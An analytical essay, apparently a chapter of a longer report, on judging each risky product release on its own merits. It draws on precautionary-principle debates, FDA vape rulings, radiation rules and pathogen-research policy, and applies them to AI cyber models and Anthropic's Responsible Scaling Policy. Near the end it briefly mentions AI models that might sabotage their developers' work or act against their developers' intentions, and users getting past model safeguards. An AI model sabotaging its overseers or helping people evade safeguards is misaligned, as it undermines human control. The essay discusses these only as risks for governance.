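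Restrictions can do harm in two ways. They can block something that would have protected people, as when long safety trials keep a good drug from patients who need it. They can also push people towards a substitute that is just as bad, as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal. When the US government considered tighter limits on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its environmental agency worried that the cost would close small water companies, and that their customers would dig wells with even more arsenic.

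Someone who had to avoid every possible risk would also have no acceptable option for a tool like GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to approved security professionals. Giving it to security teams might help an attacker who gets through the vetting. Withholding it might leave a hospital with a flaw the tool would have found. Vetting customers more strictly might shut out the small clinics that most need help.

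Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one risk at a time. They also feel losses more keenly than missed gains, so they notice the harm a new product does more than the harm it would have prevented. If a criminal uses a newly released model to rob a bank, people will know which model it was, but they won't be able to identify a robbery that a withheld model would have stopped.

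Defenders of the principle reply that hardly anyone holds the rule Sunstein attacks. They say most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This seems to describe the Rio Declaration accurately, but it doesn't settle the hard cases, where releasing a model and withholding it could each plausibly lead to severe harm.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids those cases by limiting the principle to situations where the choice is fairly easy. He would apply the maximin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only under certain conditions. These include that nobody can estimate the probabilities, that the alternatives could end in catastrophe, and that people would give up little they care about by taking the precaution. A defensive hacking tool is unlikely to meet these conditions. Withholding it would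 not rule out catastrophe, since attackers may already have a similar model, and security teams would lose something they care about a great deal.

### Steel's reply

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel tries to defend a version of the principle that can handle harder cases. In his version, if an activity might cause a given harm, and the evidence reaches a given level, then people should take a given precaution. The harm, the level of evidence and the precaution can vary from case to case, but the choice of all three is limited by proportionality, which means that the precaution must match how plausible and how severe the threat is. Steel makes this more precise with two requirements.

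Steel calls one requirement consistency, which means that the version of the precautionary principle someone uses to justify a precaution must not also count against it. He argues, for example, that climate change could be catastrophic for many millions of people, while a carbon tax that prevented it would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of the world's economic output by 2050. That is a lot of money but not a catastrophe, so a rule against risking catastrophe supports the tax without also forbidding it. The other requirement, efficiency, is that people choose the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test.

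A precautionary rule might be to avoid any choice that, on credible evidence, could let attackers shut down a power grid. If selling an exploit-writing model to everyone could do that, the rule counts against doing so. But a complete ban might fail the same test, because the companies that run the grid would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Giving the model only to those companies could pass, provided the vetting works. If safeguards that block exploit-writing would protect the grid just as well and cost less, selling the model with those safeguards would be more efficient.

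Sunstein's objection therefore doesn't defeat every precautionary principle strong enough to require action, but it does show that anyone proposing a restriction must check whether the restriction could cause the same kind of harm. Steel accepts this and rejects the simpler answer of ignoring far-fetched risks. That answer fails whenever the evidence that the precaution would cause harm is as good as the evidence that the product would.

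Steel's version leaves much to judgment. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Steel for never saying what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. An AI company could pass or fail the consistency test depending on whether it called a week without hospital computers catastrophic.

The reviewer also worries that the same danger may be counted two or three times, since Steel wants caution in the science, in the choice of rule and in the rule itself. In an AI company, the testers might assume the worst about a model's abilities, the safety team might then set a low threshold for danger, and the directors might leave a further margin below it. Each group could think it was adding only a little caution. The company could avoid this by asking its testers for their best estimate and a range, and leaving the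 caution to the people who decide.

### Weighing one risk against another

In their book *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguish the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the measure creates or increases. Wiener's *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020) sums up their advice as confront, compare and innovate. That means looking for all the important effects of a decision, weighing them against each other, and then trying to find a new option that reduces several risks at once, which Graham and Wiener called a "risk-superior" move.

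Airbags are one example, with separate figures for two related products. According to US government data cited in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998), driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers by early 1997. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

Together, the two kinds of airbag had saved about 33 people for every person they killed. But the driver's airbag had saved 79 for each person it killed, and the passenger's airbag only five. A carmaker that defended the passenger airbag with the combined figure would be relying mostly on lives saved by the driver's airbag, which would have kept saving lives without the passenger airbag.

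The passenger airbag saved more people than it killed, so it might still pass the incremental test. Graham and Wiener advise continuing to look for better options. Weakening the airbag would save some children but fail to save some adults. Putting children in the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the person in front of them could save more of both.

Steel says this kind of analysis is biased because the people who use it mostly discuss the harms of regulation and seldom its unexpected benefits. The reviewer replies that this criticism applies to those people, not to the method. Wiener says that he and Graham called for the analysis to include both harms and benefits from the start. He also thinks risk regulation has almost certainly helped more than it has hurt. The same analysis can support tighter rules, for example if checking customers' identities to stop hackers also made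 fraud harder.

### The argument for judging each product separately

These ideas can be combined into an argument for making each product earn its own justification:

1. Name the risk that releasing this product adds.
2. Name the benefit that people would lose if the company did not release it.
3. Look for a less risky way to get that benefit.
4. Make whoever imposes the remaining risk show that the benefit is worth it.

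The second step applies the incremental test, so a security scanner's benefits cannot justify an unrelated coding assistant. Each step can go wrong, however.

Added risk has to be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Wiener points out that cleaning up asbestos adds to workers' risk only to the extent that it is more dangerous than the jobs they would otherwise have. Similarly, a model's added risk is what attackers can do with it that they could not do before. But attackers' existing abilities are hard to measure, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to overestimate them. Nobody can list every misuse in advance. Wiener would keep tracing further effects only while the research seems likely to improve the decision enough to justify its cost and delay.

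Benefits are at least as hard to foresee. Customers find uses for a general model that its developer never thought of, so a company that must list the benefits in advance will probably miss some. It may also overstate others. If security teams could do the same work with an older model, the new model contributes only the improvement over the old one. If a product funds protective work or makes another product safer, it would be a mistake to leave that out.

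The search for a safer alternative can delay a decision indefinitely, because critics can nearly always imagine a version of the product with better safeguards, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. The company, meanwhile, is tempted to compare a general release only with no release, ignoring the options of restricting the release or delaying it while maintainers fix more flaws. The Wingspread requirement to examine a full range of alternatives is useful here, as long as people consider the drawbacks of each alternative, including whom it would leave out.

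Placing the burden of proof on the company makes sense because it chose to create the risk, profits from the product and can test the model before anyone else. But the company can choose which tests to run and which results to publish, so the burden achieves little unless someone independent can check the evidence. Large companies can afford independent checks more easily than small ones.

It may also be unclear who is imposing the risk. Steel argues that a government that bans something is also acting, and may also do harm. Steel therefore rejects a natural defence of regulation against Sunstein, which is that releasing a harmful product does harm, and that this is worse than failing to help by withholding a useful one. If a regulator forbids a security tool and a hospital then loses its records to an attack the tool would have prevented, the ban contributed to the loss. The burden on the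 company may still be heavier, but the regulator should have to show that its restriction is likely to help.

### Interactions and small risks

Two products can be safe separately but dangerous together. One company might sell a model that is good at finding software flaws, and another a model that is good at turning known flaws into exploits. Suppose each model brings 20 units of benefit and, without the other, 5 units of harm. Attackers who have both can automate the whole job, and the total harm rises to 60. A company that considers only its own model sees a net gain of 15, but the public gets 40 units of benefit and 60 of harm, a net loss of 20.

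If one company releases its model first, the other can see the problem, because its own release would now add 55 units of harm. If both release in the same month, neither may notice. Even if they do, it isn't obvious that the second company should be the one to hold back, since the first might be able to prevent most of the harm with a cheap safeguard. Wiener points out more generally that the joint effect of several risks need not equal their sum. The risks may make each other worse or partly cancel out, so someone has to study them together.

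Small risks can also add up unnoticed if a rule ignores anything below a threshold. Suppose a rule disregards any chance of disaster under 1%, and twenty models each carry an independent 0.9% chance. All twenty would pass, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about one in six. It would be better to weigh each model's risk, however small, against its benefits, so that the total risk at least brings some benefit.

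The marginal risk argument, that a model adds little to the danger from existing ones, has a similar flaw. If every release adds 5% to the existing danger, each developer can truthfully say that its contribution is small, but after fifteen releases the danger has doubled. To see this, a regulator would have to compare the present danger with the danger at a fixed earlier date. Wiener recommends regular reviews, and mentions that some US agencies re-examine their standards every five or ten years, which would be far too slow for AI. He also warns that learning from experience won't work for a disaster so large that nobody gets a second chance, and argues that such risks are the strongest case for acting beforehand.

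So a company or regulator needs to assess products together as well as separately. A company's good overall record still doesn't justify a release, because a benefit counts only if it depends on that release.

### Supporting one release but not another

The precautionary principle can be a reason to release a product. If attackers are already breaking into hospitals and a tool would help hospitals stop them, waiting for certainty about its benefits is the kind of delay that the Rio Declaration warns against. A government could reasonably support giving GPT-5.6-Cyber to hospitals' security teams on these grounds, after checking that vetting keeps the added risk small.

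That support doesn't extend to the public release of a different model, such as Astra. To make a precautionary case for that release, OpenAI would have to say which serious threat it would reduce, and why giving Astra to vetted defenders would not reduce that threat as well. One possible answer is that small organisations that never apply for special access might get some protection from a general model that fixes their code. But evidence about GPT-5.6-Cyber and its approved users would not be enough to show this, so OpenAI would need evidence about Astra and those organisations.

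A successful defensive tool can weaken the case for releasing the riskier model. If GPT-5.6-Cyber has already helped hospitals fix most of their security flaws, Astra has fewer left to find, so it adds less protection. The same fixes also leave attackers less to exploit, so Astra adds less harm too. Which effect is larger will vary, and a company that mentions only the reduced harm leaves out the reduced benefit.

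Astra could also be worth releasing because it helps people write software, do research or run a business. These ordinary benefits belong in the comparison, but they are not precautions. Someone who thinks they outweigh the risk should argue that directly.

### The case against precaution

Critics would say that precaution sounds reasonable but would do a great deal of damage in practice. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's objection to AI. It argues that restrictions could deprive people of benefits such as faster vaccine development and discoveries about proteins, and that the benefits and dangers are both so uncertain that nobody can tell whether suffering AI's harms or going without it would be worse. Ethics Unwrapped concludes that the precautionary principle probably doesn't offer much help, but still thinks "better safe than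 sorry" is not bad advice when experts are talking about an apocalypse.

The argument is stronger for security tools than for AI in general, because delay itself helps attackers, who don't have to prove that their tools are safe or wait for approval. Suppose a tool would prevent 10 units of loss a month. A three-month review then allows 30 units of loss, so it is worth having only if it is likely to avoid more harm than that. The burden of proof also gives more weight to harms that people can already picture than to benefits that nobody has discovered yet. A company can show a regulator that its model writes exploits, but not what a million programmers will do with it next year, so requiring every product to justify itself in advance may make the most useful ones look the least justified.

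One reply is that a burden of proof need not delay a release for long. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that documenting risks is usually much easier than obeying rules about what a product may do, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases. A company could give a defensive tool to a few hundred security teams within days and keep testing it while they used it.

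Steel replies by comparing the many historical cases in which people ignored early warnings and suffered severe harm with the relatively few in which excessive caution kept a useful technology from them. Asbestos is the standard example of ignored warnings. This record supports caution about slow, hidden harms like pollution, but it is weaker evidence for caution about security software, where a few weeks' delay can mean a patch arrives after an attack.

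A sensible rule would require less proof when a company can withdraw a product quickly and only vetted people can use it, and more when anyone can get it and nobody can withdraw it. Companies could then release most defensive tools with little delay. The rule would be much stricter for a company that wanted to publish the weights of a model that writes exploits.

The critics are right that precautionary reasoning can lead people to undercount what is lost when a company withholds a product. The remedy is to count those losses for each product, including the loss of uses that are likely but hard to specify.

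## How do other fields judge risky products that promise safety?

Regulators in other fields already judge products that protect some people and hurt others. An e-cigarette can help a smoker quit, but it can also get a teenager addicted to nicotine. An airport X-ray scanner might reveal a bomb, but it exposes every passenger to radiation. An experiment that makes a virus more dangerous might help people prepare for a pandemic, but it might also start one.

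### New nicotine products

A 2009 US law requires companies to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell any new tobacco product, including e-cigarettes. The agency must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

The FDA's standard for authorising e-cigarettes covers the whole population. When the agency authorised JUUL in July 2025, it explained that the benefit to adult smokers who switch completely or smoke much less has to outweigh the risks, including the risk to young people and adults who don't currently use tobacco. It added that authorisation did not mean the products were safe.

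JUUL's history made it a hard case. The Prevent Cancer Foundation's *In a setback for youth prevention, FDA authorizes Juul* says the brand played a central role in the rise of teenage vaping, and that e-cigarette use among US high-school students more than doubled between 2017 and 2019. FDA refused JUUL's application in June 2022 for lack of evidence, mainly about toxicology, including whether harmful chemicals could leak from the pods. According to Kentucky Health News' *FDA authorizes the sale of Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes*, the company sued, judges put the ban on hold, and in 2024 FDA withdrew the ban and resumed reviewing the application.

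A year later the agency authorised the device, along with tobacco and menthol pods in two strengths each. The company had sent new information, and its evidence included a two-year study in which many adults switched completely from cigarettes. FDA's document on the menthol products was more than 90 pages long and drew on research involving 50,000 people, according to Perrone (2026) in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*.

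Juul Labs (2025) says more than two million Americans have switched completely from cigarettes by using its product. That would be a large benefit, but the figure doesn't show how many of them would have quit anyway, or how many other people took up nicotine because of JUUL. Senator Durbin's office (2025) asked the FDA what the company had fixed since 2022 and whether the agency had considered the brand's history with teenagers.

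### Flavours and the incremental test

The FDA has judged flavoured e-cigarettes by something close to the incremental test, the rule that a product must make the world better than it would be with only the other products. Because sweet flavours appeal to teenagers much more than tobacco flavour does, the agency has asked makers of flavoured e-cigarettes to show that their products help adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones do.

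A made-up example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose that when a mango e-cigarette is sold alongside a tobacco-flavoured one, 100,000 smokers switch and gain four years of healthy life each, while 60,000 teenagers take up nicotine and lose one year each. Together, the two products gain 400,000 years and lose 60,000, a large net benefit. Suppose also that if only the tobacco flavour were on sale, 90,000 smokers would switch and 5,000 teenagers would start. Adding the mango flavour therefore gains 40,000 years and loses 55,000, so it does more harm than good. FDA does not reduce its decisions to a single sum like this, but it also asks whether a flavour's added benefit outweighs its added harm.

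Few sweet flavours could meet that demand. By January 2025 FDA had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured and four menthol e-cigarettes but no dessert, candy or fruit flavours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation*. Keller and Heckman, a law firm that has represented vape makers, reports that the agency had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products.

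Two of the refused companies, Triton and Vapetasia, took their case to the Supreme Court. They had applied in September 2020 to sell liquids with names like "Jimmy the Juice Man Peachy Strawberry". According to Tobacco Control Laws' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC, d/b/a Triton Distribution*, FDA announced in August 2021 that it required studies of flavoured products, and rejected the companies' applications soon afterwards. The companies said the agency had changed the rules after they applied. Good Morning America's *Unanimous Supreme Court upholds FDA block of flavored vapes* quotes their lawyer telling reporters that they believed in the "great harm reduction potential" of their products for smokers.

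In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that FDA had not unlawfully changed its position, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) reports. The justices described the legal standard as "inherently comparative", according to the FDA Law Blog, so the agency may compare one kind of new tobacco product with another. FDA had told companies that their plans for keeping products away from teenagers were important, but then had not read these companies' plans. The justices left a lower court to decide whether that mistake could have changed the result.

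Courts still disagreed about procedure after the ruling. On 19 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out a group of FDA refusals. LAW.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026) explains that the judges treated the comparison with tobacco flavours as a new rule, which FDA should have published in draft and opened to public comment. Days later, the Ninth Circuit appeals court found that FDA had adopted the same comparison properly, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (2026). The Fifth Circuit objected to how FDA introduced the comparison, so its decision is not an argument against comparing products. It suggests that regulators who want this kind of evidence should say so before companies spend money on applications.

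### Reducing the risk instead of proving the benefit

In May 2026 FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by Glas. Buyers must prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working when separated from the phone, and the app makes random biometric checks that the registered user is the one vaping. FDA (2026) called effective age checks an "additional way" for a flavoured product to meet the standard. A company can still meet it instead by showing that the flavour's benefit to adults outweighs its risks.

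The distinction mattered because Glas had not shown an extra benefit from its fruit flavours. In a three-month study, people who tried its products were much more likely to stop smoking completely, but there was no statistically significant difference between those using mango or blueberry and those using tobacco flavour. According to Perrone, FDA staff excused the company from showing an extra benefit, reasoning that few teenagers would use the device.

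This reasoning is sound if the lock works. If almost no teenagers can use the mango version, even a small benefit to adults may be enough, and adults' enjoyment of the flavour might count too. An AI company makes a similar claim when it says that vetting or classifiers keep a dangerous capability away from criminals. Both arguments depend on the safeguard, so the reviewer should examine the evidence that it works at least as closely as the evidence of benefit.

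FDA published little of it. Perrone reports that the agency's memo on Glas was six pages long, omitted the number of smokers the company had studied, and appeared more than a month after the decision. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the flavours made no difference or the study was too small to detect one. Ten senators called the decision "shortsighted and reckless". A senior official had blocked some of the flavours in February, and the agency reversed that in the last full week of a commissioner who had been under pressure from the industry. A legal duty to weigh each product separately does not guarantee a careful review.

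### Has a safer product ever counted in favour of cigarettes?

Altria and R.J. Reynolds, two of the largest US cigarette makers, also own businesses that sell vapes and nicotine pouches, which are less harmful than cigarettes. Either company could try to argue that its vapes have saved so many smokers that the FDA should regulate its cigarettes less strictly.

FDA appears never to have accepted such an argument. The law gives companies little room to make it, because each application covers a particular product and the agency weighs the effects of selling that product. FDA has also never applied the public-health test to most cigarettes. The law exempted products that were on the US market in February 2007, and a company can usually get a newer cigarette approved by showing that it is much like an older one.

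The FDA credits a vape with the harm that smokers avoid by giving up cigarettes, even if the same company makes the cigarettes. This is the right way to judge the vape, because those smokers are better off. But it means that a company can get credit for reducing a harm it helps to cause. The same could happen with AI. If criminals use a company's general model to attack hospitals, the company's defensive tool becomes more valuable. That is a good reason to offer hospitals the tool, but it would be perverse to treat the tool's success as a reason for having released the general model.

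Because the old products were exempt, companies could keep selling the most dangerous tobacco products while safer ones waited for review. Glas applied in 2021 and waited five years. The vape and pouch businesses of Altria and R.J. Reynolds are now challenging the review rule in court. According to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, they say FDA takes years longer than the law allows while illegal Chinese products flood the market. They have an interest in saying so, but a slow review does protect products already on sale, including those that nobody reviewed.

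In May 2026, FDA responded to the backlog with guidelines that could let more unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches onto the market. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reported that senior officials in the agency's tobacco centre had not expected them. Paediatricians, public health groups and parents sued, arguing that the agency was letting companies skip a legally required review, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*.

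### Radiation: first ask whether to do it at all

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an expert body whose recommendations form the basis of radiation rules in most countries. The current version, Publication 103 (ICRP, 2007), rests on three principles. The first is justification, which means that a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm" (quoted in ICRPaedia, the commission's online guide). The second is optimisation, which means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The third limits the dose any one person may receive from regulated sources, apart from their own medical treatment.

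Someone who wants to introduce a new source of radiation must first show that it benefits people or society enough to make up for the harm, and only then consider how to reduce the dose. A company can't defend a pointless use by showing that the dose is tiny, because even a tiny risk needs a justification.

AI companies often discuss these questions in the reverse order. A company may describe a new model's safeguards at length and conclude that the remaining risk is low. In ICRP's terms, this is optimisation, which is valuable but doesn't show what people gain by having the model.

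Regulators most clearly reject trivial uses of radiation. International standards treat adding radioactive material to toys, jewellery, cosmetics or food as unjustified at almost any dose. Before such standards existed, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers the bones of their feet inside new shoes. Shop assistants could check the fit almost as well by pressing on the toe, and US states began banning the machines in the 1950s.

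Airport body scanners were a harder case because they were meant to make people safer. Around 2010, airports began using them to find explosives hidden under clothing. Some scanners used weak X-rays, and others used millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave that does not carry the same cancer risk. In November 2011 the European Commission allowed EU airports to use only scanners without X-rays. It acted through aviation security law rather than a formal ruling under the justification principle, but the reasoning is the same. Detecting bombs is an important benefit, and the dose from one X-ray scan was extremely small. But millimetre-wave scanners offered nearly all of the same benefit, so the X-ray version added a risk and very little protection.

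ICRP requires only that the net benefit be positive, and says that finding the best of all the alternatives is beyond the job of radiation authorities. The four-step argument for judging each product separately is more demanding, since it includes a search for a less risky way to get the same benefit. The scanner decision shows why that step is useful, because the X-ray machine might well have passed if it had been compared only with having no scanner.

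Radiation rules also treat a material's protective uses separately from its other uses. Many household smoke alarms contain a speck of americium, a radioactive metal, and regulators allow this because the alarms save lives and expose people to almost no radiation. If the maker of these alarms also wanted to sell americium earrings, the regulator would assess the benefits of the earrings separately.

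Governments usually apply the principle to a type of practice, such as using americium in smoke alarms, so each manufacturer doesn't have to argue the case again. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Justification of Practices Including Non Medical Human Imaging* is a guide to making these decisions consistently and openly. In medicine, doctors accept that X-rays in general do more good than harm, but they also ask whether a particular procedure is justified for a particular condition, and then whether the individual patient needs it. A head scan might be justified for serious injuries but not for a child with a small bump.

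The main weakness is that "more good than harm" is vague. It doesn't specify who decides how much passenger safety is worth, or how to compare that with a very small number of extra cancers spread over millions of people. According to its poster, *Application of the Principle of Justification* (2023), an ICRP task group aims to clarify what the phrase means in society today and on what basis people should make the judgment. The principle had been in the commission's recommendations for decades by then.

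### Making pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The best-known experiments became public in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. In nature, H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people.

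The researchers claimed two practical benefits. If scientists knew which genetic changes let the virus spread between mammals, they could look for those changes in samples from poultry farms and get an early warning. Vaccine makers could also check whether existing vaccines would work against such a virus, and start preparing better ones. The experiments also had a scientific benefit, because they showed that H5N1 could spread this way, which some experts had doubted it could ever do.

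Critics such as the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani replied in 2014 that safer methods could provide the same protection. Scientists could compare flu viruses that had already adapted to people with those that had not, or study single viral proteins that cannot infect anyone. They could also work on vaccines that protect against many strains at once, which would be useful whichever virus caused the next pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani used past infection rates in high-security laboratories to estimate that if ten laboratories did the riskier research for ten years, there would be almost a one-in-five chance that at least one worker would become infected. Most such infections would probably not spread further, but one involving a virus altered to spread easily might.

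They also doubted the early-warning benefit. Countries were testing too few viruses from poultry, and too slowly, for a list of dangerous mutations to be much use, and a mutation that matters in one strain may do little in another. Counting software flaws has a similar problem, because information protects people only if someone can act on it in time.

Defenders could fairly answer that none of the safer methods would have shown whether the whole virus could become transmissible, since a protein in a dish doesn't spread between animals. Health agencies have also used findings from this research to judge how worrying a new flu strain is. So the experiments probably did produce some knowledge that nothing else would have. The dispute is over how much that particular knowledge is worth. Nobody in the debate denied that flu research is valuable in general, but that doesn't settle the dispute.

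US policy moved towards the critics' position for several years. Rules from 2012 required funding agencies to review certain experiments on listed dangerous agents, and rules from 2014 required universities to do the same. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function work on flu and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, with a new review for experiments likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. The review required that no feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk, but reviewers looked at only a handful of projects in the following years.

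A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order required a replacement within 120 days, but the White House took more than a year.

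### From review to prohibition

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that aims for, or has a substantial risk of causing, any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules relied on lists of agents, but the new policy covers any biological agent and applies based on what the experiment could do.

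Projects that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get funding. The researcher and a committee at their institution must assess the risks and benefits in writing, and an independent board then checks that the work does not fall under the ban. The board should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. It can audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared outside the rules. A researcher who fails to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

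The policy is unclear about how benefits count. A footnote to the definition of banned research says that some of this research will help to develop medical countermeasures, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes the ban as covering the riskiest research "without commensurate benefits". So a vaccine experiment that makes a virus spread more easily might be allowed because its benefits are large, or might be banned regardless. The policy also does not repeat the 2017 condition about safer alternatives, although it requires researchers to change their experiments to avoid the banned outcomes.

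Lipsitch, who has long called for tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), which quotes him, reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Those projects were still suspended when the new policy came out, and Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that they would remain so until agencies had published their guidance and set up the reviews.

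The ASM, the professional society for microbiologists, objects that a ban will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would prefer to spend money on safer laboratories and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ASM's warning is an example of Sunstein's point about precaution, that restrictions can also lead to deaths. It is a good objection to suspending tuberculosis research but a weaker one to banning the H5N1 experiments, which could themselves cause the pandemic they were meant to prevent.

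The policy leaves two large gaps. It does not stop privately funded research, although the government says it will explore ways to do so. It also mostly exempts work done only on computers, including software that designs new biological agents. A federally funded university scientist would need a review before making a potentially dangerous virus designed by a model, but the policy would not require a review to build the model.

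### What carries over to AI models

An AI company could immediately adopt the basic test used in each of these fields and ask what a product adds to those people already have. FDA's comparison of mango with tobacco flavour is the closest precedent. For a new hacking model, the company would compare the benefits to defenders and to attackers with those of the best existing tool. A company that wanted to rely on its safeguards could follow Glas's approach, provided it published more evidence that the safeguards work.

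Deciding what to compare is difficult for a general-purpose model because it has so many uses. An e-cigarette has one main use, so a company can follow 50,000 users and count how many stopped smoking. The same AI subscription might help someone write a wedding speech, repair a hospital's software or attack it, and next year's customers will do things that nobody has thought of. A regulator could not list all these uses, so it could not approve each one.

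Medical radiation suggests a partial answer, because doctors justify particular uses of X-rays rather than X-rays in general. A company might likewise justify exploit development by vetted security firms separately from code repair for the general public. GPT-5.6-Cyber would be fairly easy to assess this way, since OpenAI offers it to a known group for a known purpose, but the general release of Astra would be much harder. The approach also depends on keeping the uses apart. This is harder with a model than with an X-ray machine in a locked room, because a user who gets past the model's safeguards can switch immediately from a justified use to an unjustified one.

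Harm from AI is also harder to measure. Health agencies can ask thousands of teenagers whether they vape, and most of the answers are probably honest, but criminals don't answer surveys about which model they used. Hackers might also find ways around a model's safeguards and sell the method to thousands of others, which teenagers don't usually do with a new e-cigarette's age check. An AI company would have to rely more on tests before release and on monitoring afterwards, and it would learn little about the worst users from a trial with well-behaved customers.

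AI also changes too fast for some of these reviews. JUUL applied in 2020 and got permission in 2025, and an AI model would be several generations out of date after a wait that long. Companies also keep changing models and their safeguards after release, so the public might use a different version from the one a reviewer approved. The 30-day and 90-day review limits for pathogen research are more realistic, though even a month is a long time if attackers already have a similar tool.

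The most important difference is that no regulator licenses general-purpose models before release. In tobacco, radiation and federally funded pathogen research, somebody outside the company or laboratory can refuse permission. An AI company judges its own evidence under rules it wrote. Even if it adopted FDA's standard word for word, the company would still decide whether it had met that standard.

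Governments could borrow part of the pathogen system without creating a licence. The US government controls pathogen research mainly by choosing what to fund, and it is also a large customer for AI. It could buy only from developers that submitted a separate assessment of each risky release to an independent board, and it could audit a sample of the releases that developers had declared harmless. A company that did no business with the government could ignore these conditions, just as a privately funded laboratory can ignore the conditions on federal research funding.

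## Do AI companies' own rules ask for a justification of each release?

No regulator licenses AI models in advance, so large developers decide what to release under rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research group GovAI. The frameworks mostly set limits on risk. Anthropic's also requires the company to explain why the benefits justify the risks, which is unusual. So far, Anthropic has given that explanation for its business as a whole.

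### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any unreleased ones that it thinks pose much greater risks of certain kinds. Each report must contain a "risk-benefit determination" that explains whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" and, if so, why.

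Anthropic doesn't define "corresponding". If the word means the benefits of the model that creates the risk, the determination is close to the incremental test. If it means any good that Anthropic does, the company could weigh a security scanner's benefits against the danger of an unrelated model. The policy somewhat supports the narrower reading, because Anthropic promises to make its assessments for each model a report covers.

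Anthropic adds that it will probably analyse similar models together, and that it will justify any grouping. This is reasonable when the models share the risk being analysed. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying system, so a tendency to sabotage its developer's work would probably appear in both. But their risks of misuse differ, because only Fable is on general release. The chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", and covers the other models in about a page.

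A new release does not trigger a Risk Report. If the new model is much more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic owes the public a shorter analysis, which need not mention benefits:

| What Anthropic must publish | When | Must it discuss benefits? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of one model's risks | On public release of a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds | No | Not specified |
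| Risk Report | Every three to six months | Yes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Risk Report in which the marginal risk argument plays a major role | Every three to six months | Yes, in more detail | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of applying the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose the board.

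Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026 and released Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in between. Its policy did not require it to explain at either release what people would gain. Anthropic leaves a longer interval between the reports because it wants them to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model. In 2024, it found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over good ones. That is a fair reason to test less often, but a report that arrives months after a release can't affect the decision to release, though it can still lead the company to tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw it.

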